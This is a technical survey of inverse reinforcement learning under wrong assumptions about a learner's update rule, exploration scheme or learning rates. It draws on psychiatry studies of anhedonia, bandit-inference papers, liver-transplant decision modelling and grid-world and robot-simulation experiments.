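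So far each update has had one learning rate, but some learners change parts of their policy at different rates in the same update. Adam, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks, scales the step for each parameter separately. Alice might learn openings quickly and endgames slowly.

Suppose one update involves captures and corners through separate parameters, as in the case above where Bob could recover the weights. If Alice's learning rate is 1 for the captures parameter and 0.25 for the corners parameter, the changes are 1 and 0.5. Bob assumes both parameters share one rate η, whose value he leaves free, so he infers weights in the ratio 2 to 1 when the true ratio is 1 to 2. His answer is unique, so he has no alternative solutions to make him doubt it, and further updates with the same pattern of rates will give him the same wrong ratio.

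Something similar happens when a learner has one rate η₊ for outcomes that are better than it expected and another rate η₋ for outcomes that are worse. Take an option that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. The learner's estimate of its value settles, on average, where the upward and downward corrections balance:

Q = η₊ / (η₊ + η₋).

If a learner updates at rate η₊ after better-than-expected outcomes and η₋ after worse-than-expected ones, its learned value for a gamble that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability will average η₊/(η₊ + η₋) in the long run. With equal rates this is 0.5, the gamble's true average. With η₊ = 0.5 and η₋ = 0.2 it is 0.71, so the learner will prefer the gamble to a certain 0.6. With the two rates swapped it is 0.29. An observer who assumes equal rates would conclude that the prize is worth 1.43 to the first learner and 0.57 to the second, when it is worth 1 to both.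 Rescaling the inferred rewards cannot remove this error, because it affects the gamble but not certain payments.

### Reward sensitivity and learning rate in people

The scale of the reward hardly matters to an engineer who wants to train an agent, but it may be exactly what a psychiatrist wants to know. Anhedonia, a core symptom of depression, is a reduced ability to feel pleasure, and people who report it respond less to rewards in many experiments. This could be because they care less about each reward or because they learn more slowly from it.

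Researchers usually study this with a delta rule, which is the one-state Q-learning update with one extra parameter:

Q ← Q + η(ρr − Q).

Here r is the reward the experimenter pays and ρ is the person's reward sensitivity, the subjective size of one unit of reward. The person chooses by a softmax with inverse temperature β, where a lower β makes choices more random. Only the product βρ affects the choices, so no amount of choice data from such a task can distinguish a person who cares half as much about money from one whose β is half as large.

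In principle, the learning rate η can be separated from βρ. If an option's value starts at zero and the option then gives n rewards in a row, the log-odds of choosing it over an option whose value stays at zero are βρ(1 − (1−η)ⁿ). For large n this approaches βρ, whatever η is. For small n it is close to nηβρ, so early on a slow, sensitive learner looks like a fast, insensitive one. The table shows two such learners, with figures calculated from the formula.

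| Rewards so far | Chance of choosing the option: η = 0.1, βρ = 5 | Chance of choosing the option: η = 0.2, βρ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 89% | 84% |
| 10 | 96% | 90% |

Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, tried to separate reward sensitivity from learning rate by pooling 392 sessions from 313 people in six earlier experiments. In all six, a cartoon face on a screen showed a short or long mouth for a tenth of a second, and people pressed one key for short and another for long. In the usual version, the lengths differed by only 1.5 millimetres. Correct answers earned money 75% of the time for one mouth and 30% of the time for the other. Participants weren't told this, but when unsure they gradually came to favour the key that paid more often, and that tendency shows how reward affects them. One experiment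 compared people with and without current depression. The others looked at depression scores in healthy volunteers, past depression, bipolar disorder in remission, a low dose of pramipexole (a drug that acts on dopamine receptors), and the threat of an electric shock.

Huys and colleagues fitted a delta-rule model to every choice, with added terms for following the instructions and for uncertainty about which mouth had appeared. Among the 255 people with complete questionnaires, those who reported more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity (p = 0.005 after correction for eight comparisons). No questionnaire measure of anhedonia was related to the learning rate. They also compared groups and found strong evidence that a difference in reward sensitivity explained the effect of depression better than a difference in learning rate did, and that a difference in learning rate better explained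 the effect of pramipexole.

The result is less firm than it sounds. Estimates of ρ and η correlated at −0.41 across sessions, and Huys and colleagues attribute at least part of that to the trade-off between the two. To check whether this trade-off had created their finding, they repeated the analysis on 70 artificial copies of the data. The median p-value was 0.04 for the link between anhedonia and ρ and 0.71 for the link with η. The finding therefore seems to come from the data rather than the fitting, but a repeat of the study could easily miss it. The group comparisons are weaker still. Including a group difference in either parameter made the data at most three times as probable as under a model with no difference (a Bayes factor of no more than 3). The comparisons support the claim that any difference between depressed people and others is in ρ, but they provide little evidence that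 there is a difference.

Even a firm result would be about the product βρ, because the model has no separate β. Huys and colleagues point out that what they call reward insensitivity could instead be a tendency to choose more randomly, and that their task cannot distinguish the two.

Other studies disagree about the learning rate. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, a 2014 review, reports that Chase and colleagues found lower learning rates in depression, and that these tracked the severity of anhedonia more closely than the diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression* (2021) found that, among depressed people, more anhedonia was associated with a lower learning rate (η) and higher sensitivity to outcomes (ρ), whereas Huys and colleagues had found lower sensitivity and no link to the learning rate. In the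 2021 study, the association disappeared when the analysis included people without depression. Estimation error could also produce some of the pattern of lower η and higher ρ, because a model that underestimates one will overestimate the other to compensate. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (2026) still describes the link between self-reported anhedonia and reward behaviour as unclear.

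### Habit mistaken for unequal learning rates

Many studies have reported that people learn faster from good news than from bad, with η₊ larger than η₋. In 2018 Katahira argued that some of these findings might be artefacts. People tend to repeat their previous choices whatever the outcome, which is called perseveration. If a model has no term for perseveration, its effect will show up in the fitted learning rates.

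Suppose a person has estimates of 0.5 for two options, learns at η = 0.5 from both wins and losses, and has β = 3. Habit adds 0.6 to the log-odds of repeating her last choice. She picks option A. If it pays 1, her estimate rises to 0.75 and the log-odds of choosing A again are 3 × 0.25 + 0.6 = 1.35. If it pays 0, her estimate falls to 0.25 and the log-odds are −0.75 + 0.6 = −0.15. An observer who knows β but has no term for habit will infer that her estimate rises by 0.45 after a win and falls by 0.05 after a loss. That requires η₊ = 0.9 and η₋ = 0.1, although both rates are really 0.5. By the formula for unequal rates, the observer will think that a coin toss between 1 and 0 is worth 0.9 to her. If she then prefers a certain 0.6 to the coin toss, the observer has to conclude that she has some extra liking for the certain option.

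Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, showed that fitting the wrong model can make a habit look like unequal learning rates, or the reverse. They simulated agents with equal rates and a habit, fitted a model with unequal rates and no habit, and found a spurious difference between the rates. They also simulated agents with unequal rates and no habit, fitted a model with equal rates and a habit, and found a spurious habit. A model with both features recovered the true values in each case.

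They next ran an online experiment with 143 people in each of two versions. People chose repeatedly between pairs of symbols that won or lost points with different probabilities. In the first version they saw only the outcome of their own choice, and in the second they saw the outcomes of both options. Without a habit term, the fits to the first version showed faster learning from wins than from losses (p < 0.001). With a term for habit that builds up over many choices, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.59). A term for only the most recent choice reduced the difference but left it significant (p = 0.03). In the second version, people had seemed to learn faster from outcomes that confirmed their choice, and the term for habit over many choices removed that effect too.

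Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed data from two published studies. The first, by Palminteri and colleagues, had 20 people in each version of the task. The apparent advantage of good news disappeared when people saw only the outcome of the option they chose, but a weak confirmation effect remained when they saw the outcomes of both options (p = 0.03). The second study, by Niv and colleagues, had 16 people and originally found faster learning from bad news. That finding held up in the reanalysis (p = 0.012), and the estimated habit was close to zero. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that Niv's task may have weakened habit because it sometimes forced people to take a given option.

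Habit can also be a bias towards alternating between actions. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* (2024) found that this bias was more common than a bias towards repeating actions in two datasets (25 of 40 people, and 16 of 21). For these people, a model without a habit term would presumably make the opposite error and infer faster learning from losses.

Assuming the wrong learning-rate schedule can also make people seem to learn at different rates from good and bad news. *Learning From Success or Failure?* (2020) examined people who played the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which some decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run. The players seemed to learn more from good news, even after controlling for repeated choices, but this bias disappeared when the model let learning rates change over time. The two models fitted about equally well (fixed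 unequal rates better described 55 people, and changing rates 54), so we can't tell from this study which is right. A falling rate could produce the bias if players' estimates start low. Most early surprises would then be pleasant, so someone who learns fast only at the beginning would learn fast mainly from pleasant surprises.

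## What happens when the assumed exploration scheme is wrong?

Even if Bob knows how and how fast Alice updates her estimates, he still has to interpret the moves she makes that she doesn't think are best. She may make them at random, out of curiosity, or because she likes them nearly as much as her favourite. Bob's conclusions about her reward depend on which of these he assumes.

The simplest setting for this question is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among the same few options. Each option gives a random reward around a fixed average, which the learner does not know at the start. There is only one state, so a choice affects later choices only through what the learner finds out. The option with the best results so far may not be the best one, but trying another may mean getting less reward that round. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses compared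 with always choosing the best option.

### Four exploration schemes

An ε-greedy learner usually picks the option with the highest average payoff so far. In a fixed share ε of rounds, it picks at random among all the options, so it explores a terrible option as often as a mediocre one.

A softmax learner picks an option less often the worse it seems, and this tendency is stronger when its inverse temperature β is higher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues remark that softmax choice models the failure to pick the best action and is not in itself a model of exploration. A softmax learner does not seek out options it knows little about.

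An upper confidence bound (UCB) learner does. It gives each option an index,

average payoff so far + c√(ln T / n),

where n is how often it has chosen the option, T is the total number of rounds and c is a constant. It always picks the option with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the learner gains experience with the option.

A Thompson sampling learner keeps a probability distribution over each option's average payoff. In every round it draws one value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. The probability that it chooses an option therefore equals the probability it currently assigns to that option being the best.

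### One record, many payoffs

Suppose Alice plays 1,000 games, opening each with either A or B. A win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0. She plays A 950 times and B 50 times, and Bob wants to know how much better A is.

If she uses UCB, choosing an opening lowers its bonus and not choosing it lets the other one catch up, so the two indices stay nearly equal. Bob can set them equal and solve for the gap between the average payoffs:

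gap = c(√(ln 1000 / 50) − √(ln 1000 / 950)) = c(0.372 − 0.085) = 0.29c.

If he assumes c = 1, he infers a gap of 0.29, and if he assumes c = 2, he infers a gap of 0.57. The more curious he thinks she is, the worse he must think B is to explain why she tried it only 50 times.

If she uses softmax, the log-odds of A against B are ln(950/50) = 2.94, and dividing by β gives the gap. With β = 5 it is 0.59. (A wrong β would only rescale the answer.)

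Under Thompson sampling, the inferred gap between A and B depends on when she played B and on how variable she thinks the results are. If she starts with no opinion and believes that single results have a standard deviation of 0.5, about right for a game she wins half the time, then after 950 games of A and 50 of B, her uncertainty about the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1/950 + 1/50) = 0.073. If she played B in 5 of the last 100 games, she thinks B has a 5% chance of being better, so her estimated gap is 1.64 standard deviations above zero, or 0.12. If she played B only once in the last 100 games, the gap is about 0.17.

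If she is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, she chooses at random in about 100 games, and about half of those choices are B. That accounts for all 50 of her B choices, however bad B is. Any positive gap therefore fits, though a tiny gap is slightly less plausible than a large one, because with a tiny gap B's average would probably have been ahead of A's for a while.

| Scheme Bob assumes | Inferred gap between A and B |
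|---|---|
| UCB, c = 1 | 0.29 |
| UCB, c = 2 | 0.57 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 0.59 |
| Thompson sampling, B chosen 5 times in the last 100 games | 0.12 |
| Thompson sampling, B chosen once in the last 100 games | 0.17 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | any positive gap |

Strictly, these are gaps between Alice's estimates, which are themselves noisy. After fifty games with B, her average for it is uncertain by about 0.07. That is small compared with the differences in the table, so most of Bob's uncertainty comes from not knowing her exploration scheme.

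An observer can infer payoffs from exploration only if the payoffs influence when and how often the learner explores and the observer knows how they do. A UCB learner returns to B sooner when B looks nearly as good as A, so the number of returns measures the gap between them. If the learner is ε-greedy, that number measures ε instead, because the returns happen at random. To judge whether fifty tries of B are a lot or a few, the observer would need to know how many Alice would have made if she had thought B was terrible, which isn't in the record.

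### How curiosity looks like liking

In the table, Bob at least always gets the sign right. He can lose that as well if he starts watching in the middle.

Suppose Alice has already played A 400 times and won 60% of those games. Then someone shows her B, which wins only 40%, and Bob starts watching. If she uses UCB with c = 1 and T = 1,000, the index of A is 0.6 + 0.13 = 0.73, and the index of B is unlimited until she tries it. If her results with B match its true average, its index stays above A's until she has played it 63 times in a row. In the first 100 games that Bob sees, she plays B 65 times and A 35 times. Assuming softmax with β = 5, he infers that B is better by ln(65/35)/5 = 0.12, when it is worse by 0.20. In most of these games, she is exploring an opening she had never tried, but under his model only a higher reward for B can explain why she plays it more often.

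The error is milder when Bob sees everything from the first round and all the options are equally new. UCB and softmax learners both end up choosing better options more often, so he can rank the options by how often the learner chose them. But he can still misjudge the gaps between their rewards. Suppose the learner plays three openings 900, 80 and 20 times. Under UCB, the third opening's reward is 2.4 times as far below the first's as the second's is, compared with 1.6 times under softmax. Adjusting c or β can't remove this difference, because changing either constant scales both gaps by the same factor.

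### Inferring payoffs from a known scheme

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, worked out how much an observer can learn when it does know the scheme, for learners that explore by UCB or a related scheme called successive elimination. The observer sees a single sequence of choices and no payoffs. The payoffs lie between 0 and 1, one option is strictly the best, and the observer knows that option's average payoff. If it doesn't know that average, it can still estimate how far the other options' averages fall below it.

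There is a proven limit on how accurately any observer can infer the payoffs. If a learner tries an option n times on average, with n at least 1, then for any method of inference there are payoffs for which the expected error about that option is at least 1/(16√n). The proof covers win-or-lose payoffs with averages between 1/4 and 3/4. The limit holds because the choices cannot contain more information about an option than the payoffs behind them did, and n noisy payoffs determine an average only to within about 1/√n.

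Knowing that the learner does well in the long run is not enough to get near this limit. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner that chooses at random for about T^(2/3) of its T rounds and then sticks to whatever has paid best. Its average regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows, but its choices reveal only which option is best, not how much worse the others are. With T = 1,000, the random phase lasts 100 rounds, so on average it would play B 50 times and A 950 times, which matches Alice's record.

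Even when the learner has lower regret, a fixed formula cannot reliably recover the reward gap from the counts alone. Good learners try an inferior option about ln T/gap² times in T rounds, up to a constant, so one could estimate the gap as C₀√(ln T/n), where n is the number of times the option was tried and C₀ is fixed. Guo and colleagues show that the error of this estimate does not shrink as T grows. The correct constant depends on the learner's exploration scheme, so a wrong C₀ leaves the estimate off by the same proportion after a million rounds as after a thousand.

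The paper's own method for UCB also uses the order of the choices. The observer takes the most frequent option to be the best. For every other option, it finds the last time the learner chose that option before going back to the best one. The inferior option had the higher index at that choice and the lower index by the time the learner went back. Since a single extra try barely changes the index, the two indices must have been nearly equal at that choice, and the gap between the options' rewards is the difference between their bonuses. For the paper's standard UCB learner, with c = √2, the gap is 0.41 if Alice last tried B near the end and 0.37 if her 50th and last try of B came in game 600.

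A successive elimination learner tries all remaining options in turn and permanently drops an option once its average falls behind the best by twice the width of a confidence interval. The observer estimates the gap as twice that width at the moment the learner drops the option. For Alice's record this gives 1.05, which is impossible because payoffs run from 0 to 1. An elimination learner with the paper's constants would not have dropped B after 50 tries, so in this case Bob could rule out successive elimination.

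For both schemes, Guo and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most a constant times √(ln(n√K)/n), where K is the number of options. This matches the lower limit except for the logarithm. The guarantee holds only for long records. With two options, a gap of 0.4 and the standard bonus, it starts at about 3,200 rounds, so it would not cover Alice's 1,000 games.

With two options, the error is roughly √(gap/regret), so when a learner explores more and loses more reward, its rewards can be estimated more accurately. In simulations with two options paying 1 and 0.5 on average, the squared error fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to regret, consistent with this formula. Guo and colleagues also applied the method to the search for a good battery-charging protocol, where each protocol is an option and the payoff is the battery's lifetime. They simulated a UCB search over 20 protocols,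 with lifetimes fitted to experimental data and physical simulations, and the estimates for the protocols they tracked improved as the search got longer.

In all these experiments the observer assumed the same scheme that had generated the choices. The paper does consider an observer that knows the form of the bonus but not its constant. Such an observer can estimate the gaps up to a common factor, so it can still find that one option is twice as far behind as another. That does not help when the bonus has a different form, as the three openings showed. Guo and colleagues left learners that choose at random to future work and noted that people are known to do so.

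Later papers extend the method to other known schemes. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) infers the reward from one sequence of choices by a learner that uses Phased Elimination. It covers problems with many options whose payoffs depend linearly on their features. *IBCB* (2024) handles deterministic and randomised learners by solving a single quadratic program.

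### When the options change every round

Surgeons allocating livers never face the same options twice. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) models this problem as a contextual bandit, in which each option has a list of features and its average payoff is a weighted sum of them. The learner does not know the weights, and an observer tries to infer both the true weights and how the learner's beliefs about them changed.

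The assumed learner combines Thompson sampling with softmax. It represents its beliefs about the weights as a normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Σ. In each round it draws a set of weights from this distribution, scores the options with them and chooses by softmax. It then sees a payoff r for an option with features x and updates by Bayes' rule:

Σ′ = (Σ⁻¹ + xxᵀ/σ²)⁻¹

m′ = Σ′(Σ⁻¹m + rx/σ²)

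Here σ² is the variance of the payoffs. The more certain the learner already is, the less a new payoff changes its beliefs. The observer sees no payoffs, so it samples payoffs and weights that would make the observed choices likely. It then uses these samples to improve its guess of the true weights and the starting beliefs, and repeats.

Hüyük and colleagues tested this with features from records of American liver transplants and simulated decision-makers. Each run had 500 donated livers, each with two candidate patients. The true weights came from a regression on how long patients survived. Of the seven decision-makers, only one fits the assumed scheme. The "optimistic" one adds a bonus for uncertainty, as in UCB, and the "greedy" one acts on its average beliefs without sampling. Both still update by Bayes' rule, so only their exploration differs from the assumption. Three others don't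 follow Bayes' rule. One switches suddenly from equal weights to the true ones, one moves there in a straight line, and one reaches the true weights and then partly forgets them. The last already knows the true weights.

The table gives the error in the inferred weights (the sum of absolute differences, averaged over five runs). Guessing that all features matter equally gives an error of 0.477.

| Simulated decision-maker | Observer assuming sampling and Bayes' rule | Observer assuming an expert |
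|---|---|---|
| Already knows the weights | 0.121 | 0.252 |
| Sampling (as assumed) | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| Optimistic | 0.148 | 0.258 |
| Greedy | 0.141 | 0.266 |
| Sudden switch | 0.161 | 0.237 |
| Straight line | 0.225 | 0.266 |
| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.246 | 0.251 |

Assuming the wrong exploration scheme did no measurable harm here. The errors for the optimistic and greedy learners were about the same as for the learner the observer assumed. This is probably because the patients differ in every round, so a choice between a sicker patient and a better-matched one reveals something about the weights even if the learner never explores on purpose. In Alice's game, only exploration reveals the size of the gap. All the simulated learners also used the softmax step that the observer assumed, with β = 20.

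Wrong assumptions about belief updates do more harm than wrong assumptions about exploration. For the learner that partly forgets, modelling the learning gave essentially no advantage over assuming it was an expert. The other comparisons are less certain than they look, because there were only five runs. In the first four rows, the standard errors for the observer that assumes an expert were between 0.11 and 0.24, large enough to account for the differences.

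Hüyük and colleagues also ran two methods with different assumptions about how learners improve. Jacq and colleagues' method, which in this setting amounts to assuming that the learner becomes less random over time, did about as well as assuming the learner is an expert. T-REX, which assumes that later choices earn more than earlier ones, had an error of about 1.4 to 1.5, three times that of the uninformed guess. Later patients may be sicker, so a better policy need not produce better outcomes.

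A second version of the observer assumes no update rule, only that beliefs drift smoothly. For the learner that switched suddenly, it tracked beliefs better than the Bayesian version (an error of 0.150 against 0.234). But it estimates only what the learner seems to value at each moment, not the true weights.

Hüyük and colleagues applied this version to 2,500 real transplant decisions. Two blood measurements, INR and creatinine, became more important to the inferred beliefs during the 2000s, less important towards the end of the decade, and more important again from 2015. MELD, a scoring system that gives heavy weight to both, was introduced in 2002. Exceptions to it then became common, and they were capped in 2015. These policy changes match the shifts well, but they also suggest that some of the change came from doctors following a new rule rather than from what they learned about payoffs.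 Nobody knows the doctors' true weights. Hüyük and colleagues say they describe how people effectively behave and don't claim to identify their real intentions.

### A robot with the wrong model of the person it helps

An observer that acts on its inference can do more harm, because its actions change what the learner experiences. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that helps a person who is still finding out what they like. In each round, the person suggests an option and the robot picks one, which may be different. The person then sees the payoff, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

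Chan and colleagues prove that a robot that ignores the person's learning can make a permanent mistake. Suppose the robot chooses between two options for a person, who knows the average payoff of only one and always suggests whichever looks better so far. The robot treats the person as a slightly careless expert, so it picks the option they have suggested most often. With some probability, an unlucky early result puts the person off the unknown option even though it is better, and both settle on the known one for good. A robot that knows it is helping a learner can avoid this by trying every option now and then, less and less often over time. The pair then settles on the best option, as long as the person most often suggests the one with the highest average so far.

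In the experiments, simulated people chose among four options that paid 0 or 1, over 50 rounds. Each person followed ε-greedy (with ε = 0.1), Thompson sampling, or one of three other schemes. "Win-stay, lose-shift" repeats an option after a payoff of 1 and otherwise switches to another at random. "Upper credible limit" (UCL) combines a bonus for uncertainty with softmax noise, and researchers have used it to model people. The Gittins index is optimal for a learner that discounts future payoffs.

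In one test, Chan and colleagues had an observer estimate the payoffs from five of a person's choices. They scored the estimate by the log of the probability density it gave to the true payoffs, which was 0 before the observer saw any choices. An observer that knew the person's exploration scheme scored above 0 in every case, from 0.02 for Thompson sampling to 0.95 for win-stay, lose-shift. An observer that assumed the person was a careless expert scored −0.23 for ε-greedy, −0.23 for Thompson sampling and −0.30 for UCL, so for these three schemes its estimate was worse than if it had seen no choices.

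In another test, they trained a neural network to be the best robot for each kind of person, then paired every robot with every person. The table shows how much each robot changed the person's total reward over 50 rounds, compared with the person choosing alone.

| Robot assumes | Person is ε-greedy | Person uses win-stay, lose-shift | Person uses Thompson sampling | Person uses UCL | Person uses Gittins index | Person is a careless expert |
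|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | −0.60 | 3.75 | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Thompson sampling | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
| Careless expert | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | 1.46 |

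Across the five kinds of learner, a robot with the right model added 1.64 on average. A robot that assumed one of the other learning schemes lost 0.24 on average, and in 11 of the 20 such pairings the person would have done better alone. A robot that assumed a careless expert, and so had no model of learning, usually did worse still, losing 1.27 on average.

Only a robot trained for ε-greedy people helped an ε-greedy person, but it also helped people who used win-stay, lose-shift, Thompson sampling or UCL. This may be because an ε-greedy person's odd choices are pure noise. A robot that has learned to ignore odd choices loses some information about other people but is not misled. Robots trained for UCL or Thompson sampling have learned to treat odd choices as signs of promise or uncertainty, so they would mistake noise for information.

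The results also partly reflect how well the robots were trained. A robot can always match the person's performance by copying their suggestions, so the −0.71 for a robot with the correct Gittins model is a failure of optimisation. Differences of that size elsewhere in the table may therefore mean little.

A person who learns poorly alone can still be easy to help. Win-stay, lose-shift is a poor scheme because it abandons good options after a single loss. But a robot that knows the person uses it can infer every payoff, since the person repeats a suggestion after a payoff of 1 and changes it after a 0. With such a robot, the person's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best scheme without help. Across 12 variants of the schemes, the pair's regret tended to be lower when the person's first suggestions carried more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82). These results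 depend on the robot knowing the person's scheme, and regret doubled when the robot assumed the same person was an expert who sometimes makes mistakes.

Chan and colleagues' experiments included no real people. One of them, in a later blog post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, calls the setting perhaps too simple to be interesting and wishes that an application to real human data had replaced much of the paper. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2019) paired real people with artificial agents on bandit tasks in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*. Their results suggest that people differ in how they explore and may do better with agents that match their strategy. If so, an observer that assumes one exploration scheme for everybody will be wrong about some people, even if it is right about the average person.

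## How well do existing methods survive a wrong learning rule in experiments?

In experiments, methods that assume the wrong learning rule have done better than the calculations in the previous sections suggest. Jacq and colleagues and Ramponi and colleagues both tested their methods on simulated learners that did not follow the assumed rule. In most cases, a new agent trained on the inferred reward did about as well as the learner or better. But both groups measured success mainly by return, and an agent can earn a high return after training on a reward quite unlike the learner's.

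### Four learners in a grid world

Jacq and colleagues tested their formula, which assumes soft policy improvements, in the grid world where they had first checked it. The best possible score there is 5.68, and an agent that chooses at random scores −19.7. This time the observer had to estimate the learner's policies from 1,000 state-action pairs seen after each of the learner's updates. It always assumed a temperature of 0.7, but the true value was 0.3.

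One learner used soft policy iteration, which repeats soft policy improvements and so follows the assumed update rule. Another used soft value iteration, which updates its value estimates from its own earlier estimates, without first working out what each action is worth under its current policy. A third was a Q-learner with softmax choices. The fourth, "random improvements", did not learn. Jacq and colleagues generated 15 policies at random points between random play and the best policy, and showed the observer the first ten.

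| Learner | Score of an agent trained on the inferred reward | Learner's best score | Updates seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration (as assumed) | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

The scores are averages over ten runs. Jacq and colleagues conclude that their method is "rather agnostic" to the learner's algorithm, because the observer equals or beats the learner in every row.

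Outscoring the learner is easy because it stopped before it had finished learning, so comparing the observers with one another better shows the effect of a wrong rule. The observer of the soft value iterator did as well as the observer that assumed the correct update rule. The observer of the Q-learner scored 1.03 less, although it saw 50 updates instead of 3. If the ± figures are standard deviations, that gap is about four standard errors; if they are standard errors, it is little more than one. On a scale from random play to the best possible score, all four observers scored between 92% and 96%, so the test barely distinguishes a good inferred reward from a mediocre one.

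Soft value iteration turns out to be an easy case. Let Q̂ₖ be the learner's estimates after k updates and πₖ the softmax of those estimates. Putting πₖ and πₖ₊₁ into the formula gives, up to shaping,

r(s,a) − γE[Σₐ′ πₖ(a′|s′) (Q̂ₖ₊₁(s′,a′) − Q̂ₖ(s′,a′))].

The error is the amount by which the learner's estimates for the next state are still changing. If the estimates all rise or fall by the same amount, the error is a constant, which is harmless in a task that never ends. The error disappears as the estimates settle.

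The random improvements are a weak test for a different reason. If each policy is a weighted average of random play and the best policy, the best action is the most common one in every state, so an observer could find it by counting actions, without inferring any reward.

The wrong temperature adds little difficulty, because it only rescales the inferred reward. It probably explains part of the gap between 4.68 and 5.68 in the first row, though, since an agent trained on an inflated reward chooses less randomly than would maximize the score. Jacq and colleagues did not try a wrong discount factor, which would have been a harder test.

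### Simulated robots

Jacq and colleagues then ran tests in four standard robot simulations: Reacher (an arm that reaches for a target), Hopper (a single leg), HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Ant (a four-legged walker). The learners used PPO, which carries part of its old policy into each new one and so breaks the assumed rule. Each learner ran 32 simulations in parallel, but the observer saw only one of them, which gave it 2,048 state-action pairs per update. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the learner's first observed policy and 1 is its last.

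| Task | Learner's updates shown to the observer | Score of the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 10 to 20 | 1.54 ± 0.11 |
| HalfCheetah | 30 to 40 | 1.40 ± 0.25 |
| Ant | every fifth from 10 to 30 | 1.53 ± 0.60 |
| Hopper | every fifth from 10 to 30 | −0.99 ± 0.78 |

The new agent clearly outperformed the learner in three of the four tasks. Jacq and colleagues compared its scores with those of two methods that learn from experts, which score between 0.80 and 1.15 on a scale where 1 is a nearly optimal policy. They took the results for those two methods from other papers and acknowledge that the absolute scores differ.

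Much of the success could come from imitation. In the robot tasks (though not in the grid world), the inferred reward starts as the logarithm of a policy fitted to the learner's last observed run. The algorithm takes 3,000 gradient steps to compute this starting point and 1,000 to fit the reward to the sequence of updates. The new agent's policy also starts as a copy of the learner's last run.

An agent can outperform the learner using a reward built only by imitating it. Suppose a learner chooses between two actions, picks the better one 80% of the time, and earns 1 for it and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.8. If each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability (−0.22 and −1.61), an agent that maximises this reward always picks the better action and earns 1. It does better by removing the learner's randomness, but it has learned nothing about the size of the true reward. Jacq and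 colleagues do not report how an agent does on their imitation-based starting reward alone, so we can't tell how much the observed updates contributed.

The choice of updates also improves the results. The formula wrongly counts a PPO learner's habits as rewards, but by the tenth or thirtieth update many of those habits are good, so an agent that learns them will score well. This choice also leaves out the early mistakes that were supposed to make a learner more informative than an expert.

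The method failed badly on Hopper. Its score of −0.99 means that the new agent finished about as far below the learner's first observed policy as the learner's last one was above it. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer inferred a reward for falling, because the robot often falls early in training. The inferred rewards may instead have been too low overall. A fall ends the run, so if every step has a negative reward, the best policy is to fall at once. Low rewards can't be the whole explanation, since Ant runs can also end early and the method worked there.

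### A gradient method on the same kinds of learner

Ramponi and colleagues' least-squares method, LOGEL, assumes that the learner follows the gradient of its return. They compared it with Jacq and colleagues' formula in a grid world with five regions, whose true rewards were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The learners used Q-learning, soft policy improvement, soft value iteration and G(PO)MDP. Only G(PO)MDP, which estimates the policy gradient from sampled runs, fits LOGEL's assumption. The Q-learner and the soft value iterator also explored ε-greedily, but the observer modelled them as softmax learners.

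Ramponi and colleagues found that, over 20 runs, LOGEL recovered the reward weights of all four learners. Jacq and colleagues' formula did not recover the policy-gradient learner's weights, and it needed more updates than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration. Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the learner's actions and infers no reward, could only copy the last policy observed.

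The plots for the four learners show the return of an agent trained on the inferred weights, which is weaker evidence of recovery than the distance between the inferred and true weights. Ramponi and colleagues plotted that distance only in a separate test, where the learner followed the gradient and the observer had its exact policy parameters. LOGEL also had a lot of help. It was given which squares belonged to the same region, so it had to infer only five numbers, and the true reward was certain to be among its candidates.

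These results seem to contradict the claim that the formula works regardless of the learner's algorithm, but the two papers tested different things. Jacq and colleagues had no plain policy-gradient learner in their grid world, and the formula fails on such a learner because it hardly adjusts actions it rarely takes. They also showed the observer 50 updates of the Q-learner, while the comparison by Ramponi and colleagues covered about 30, and the formula's error for a Q-learner shrinks as the learner's estimates become accurate. Finally, Jacq and colleagues counted it a success if the observer matched a learner that had stopped early, while Ramponi and colleagues compared the observer with the best possible return, so the same inferred reward can pass the first, easier test and fail the second.

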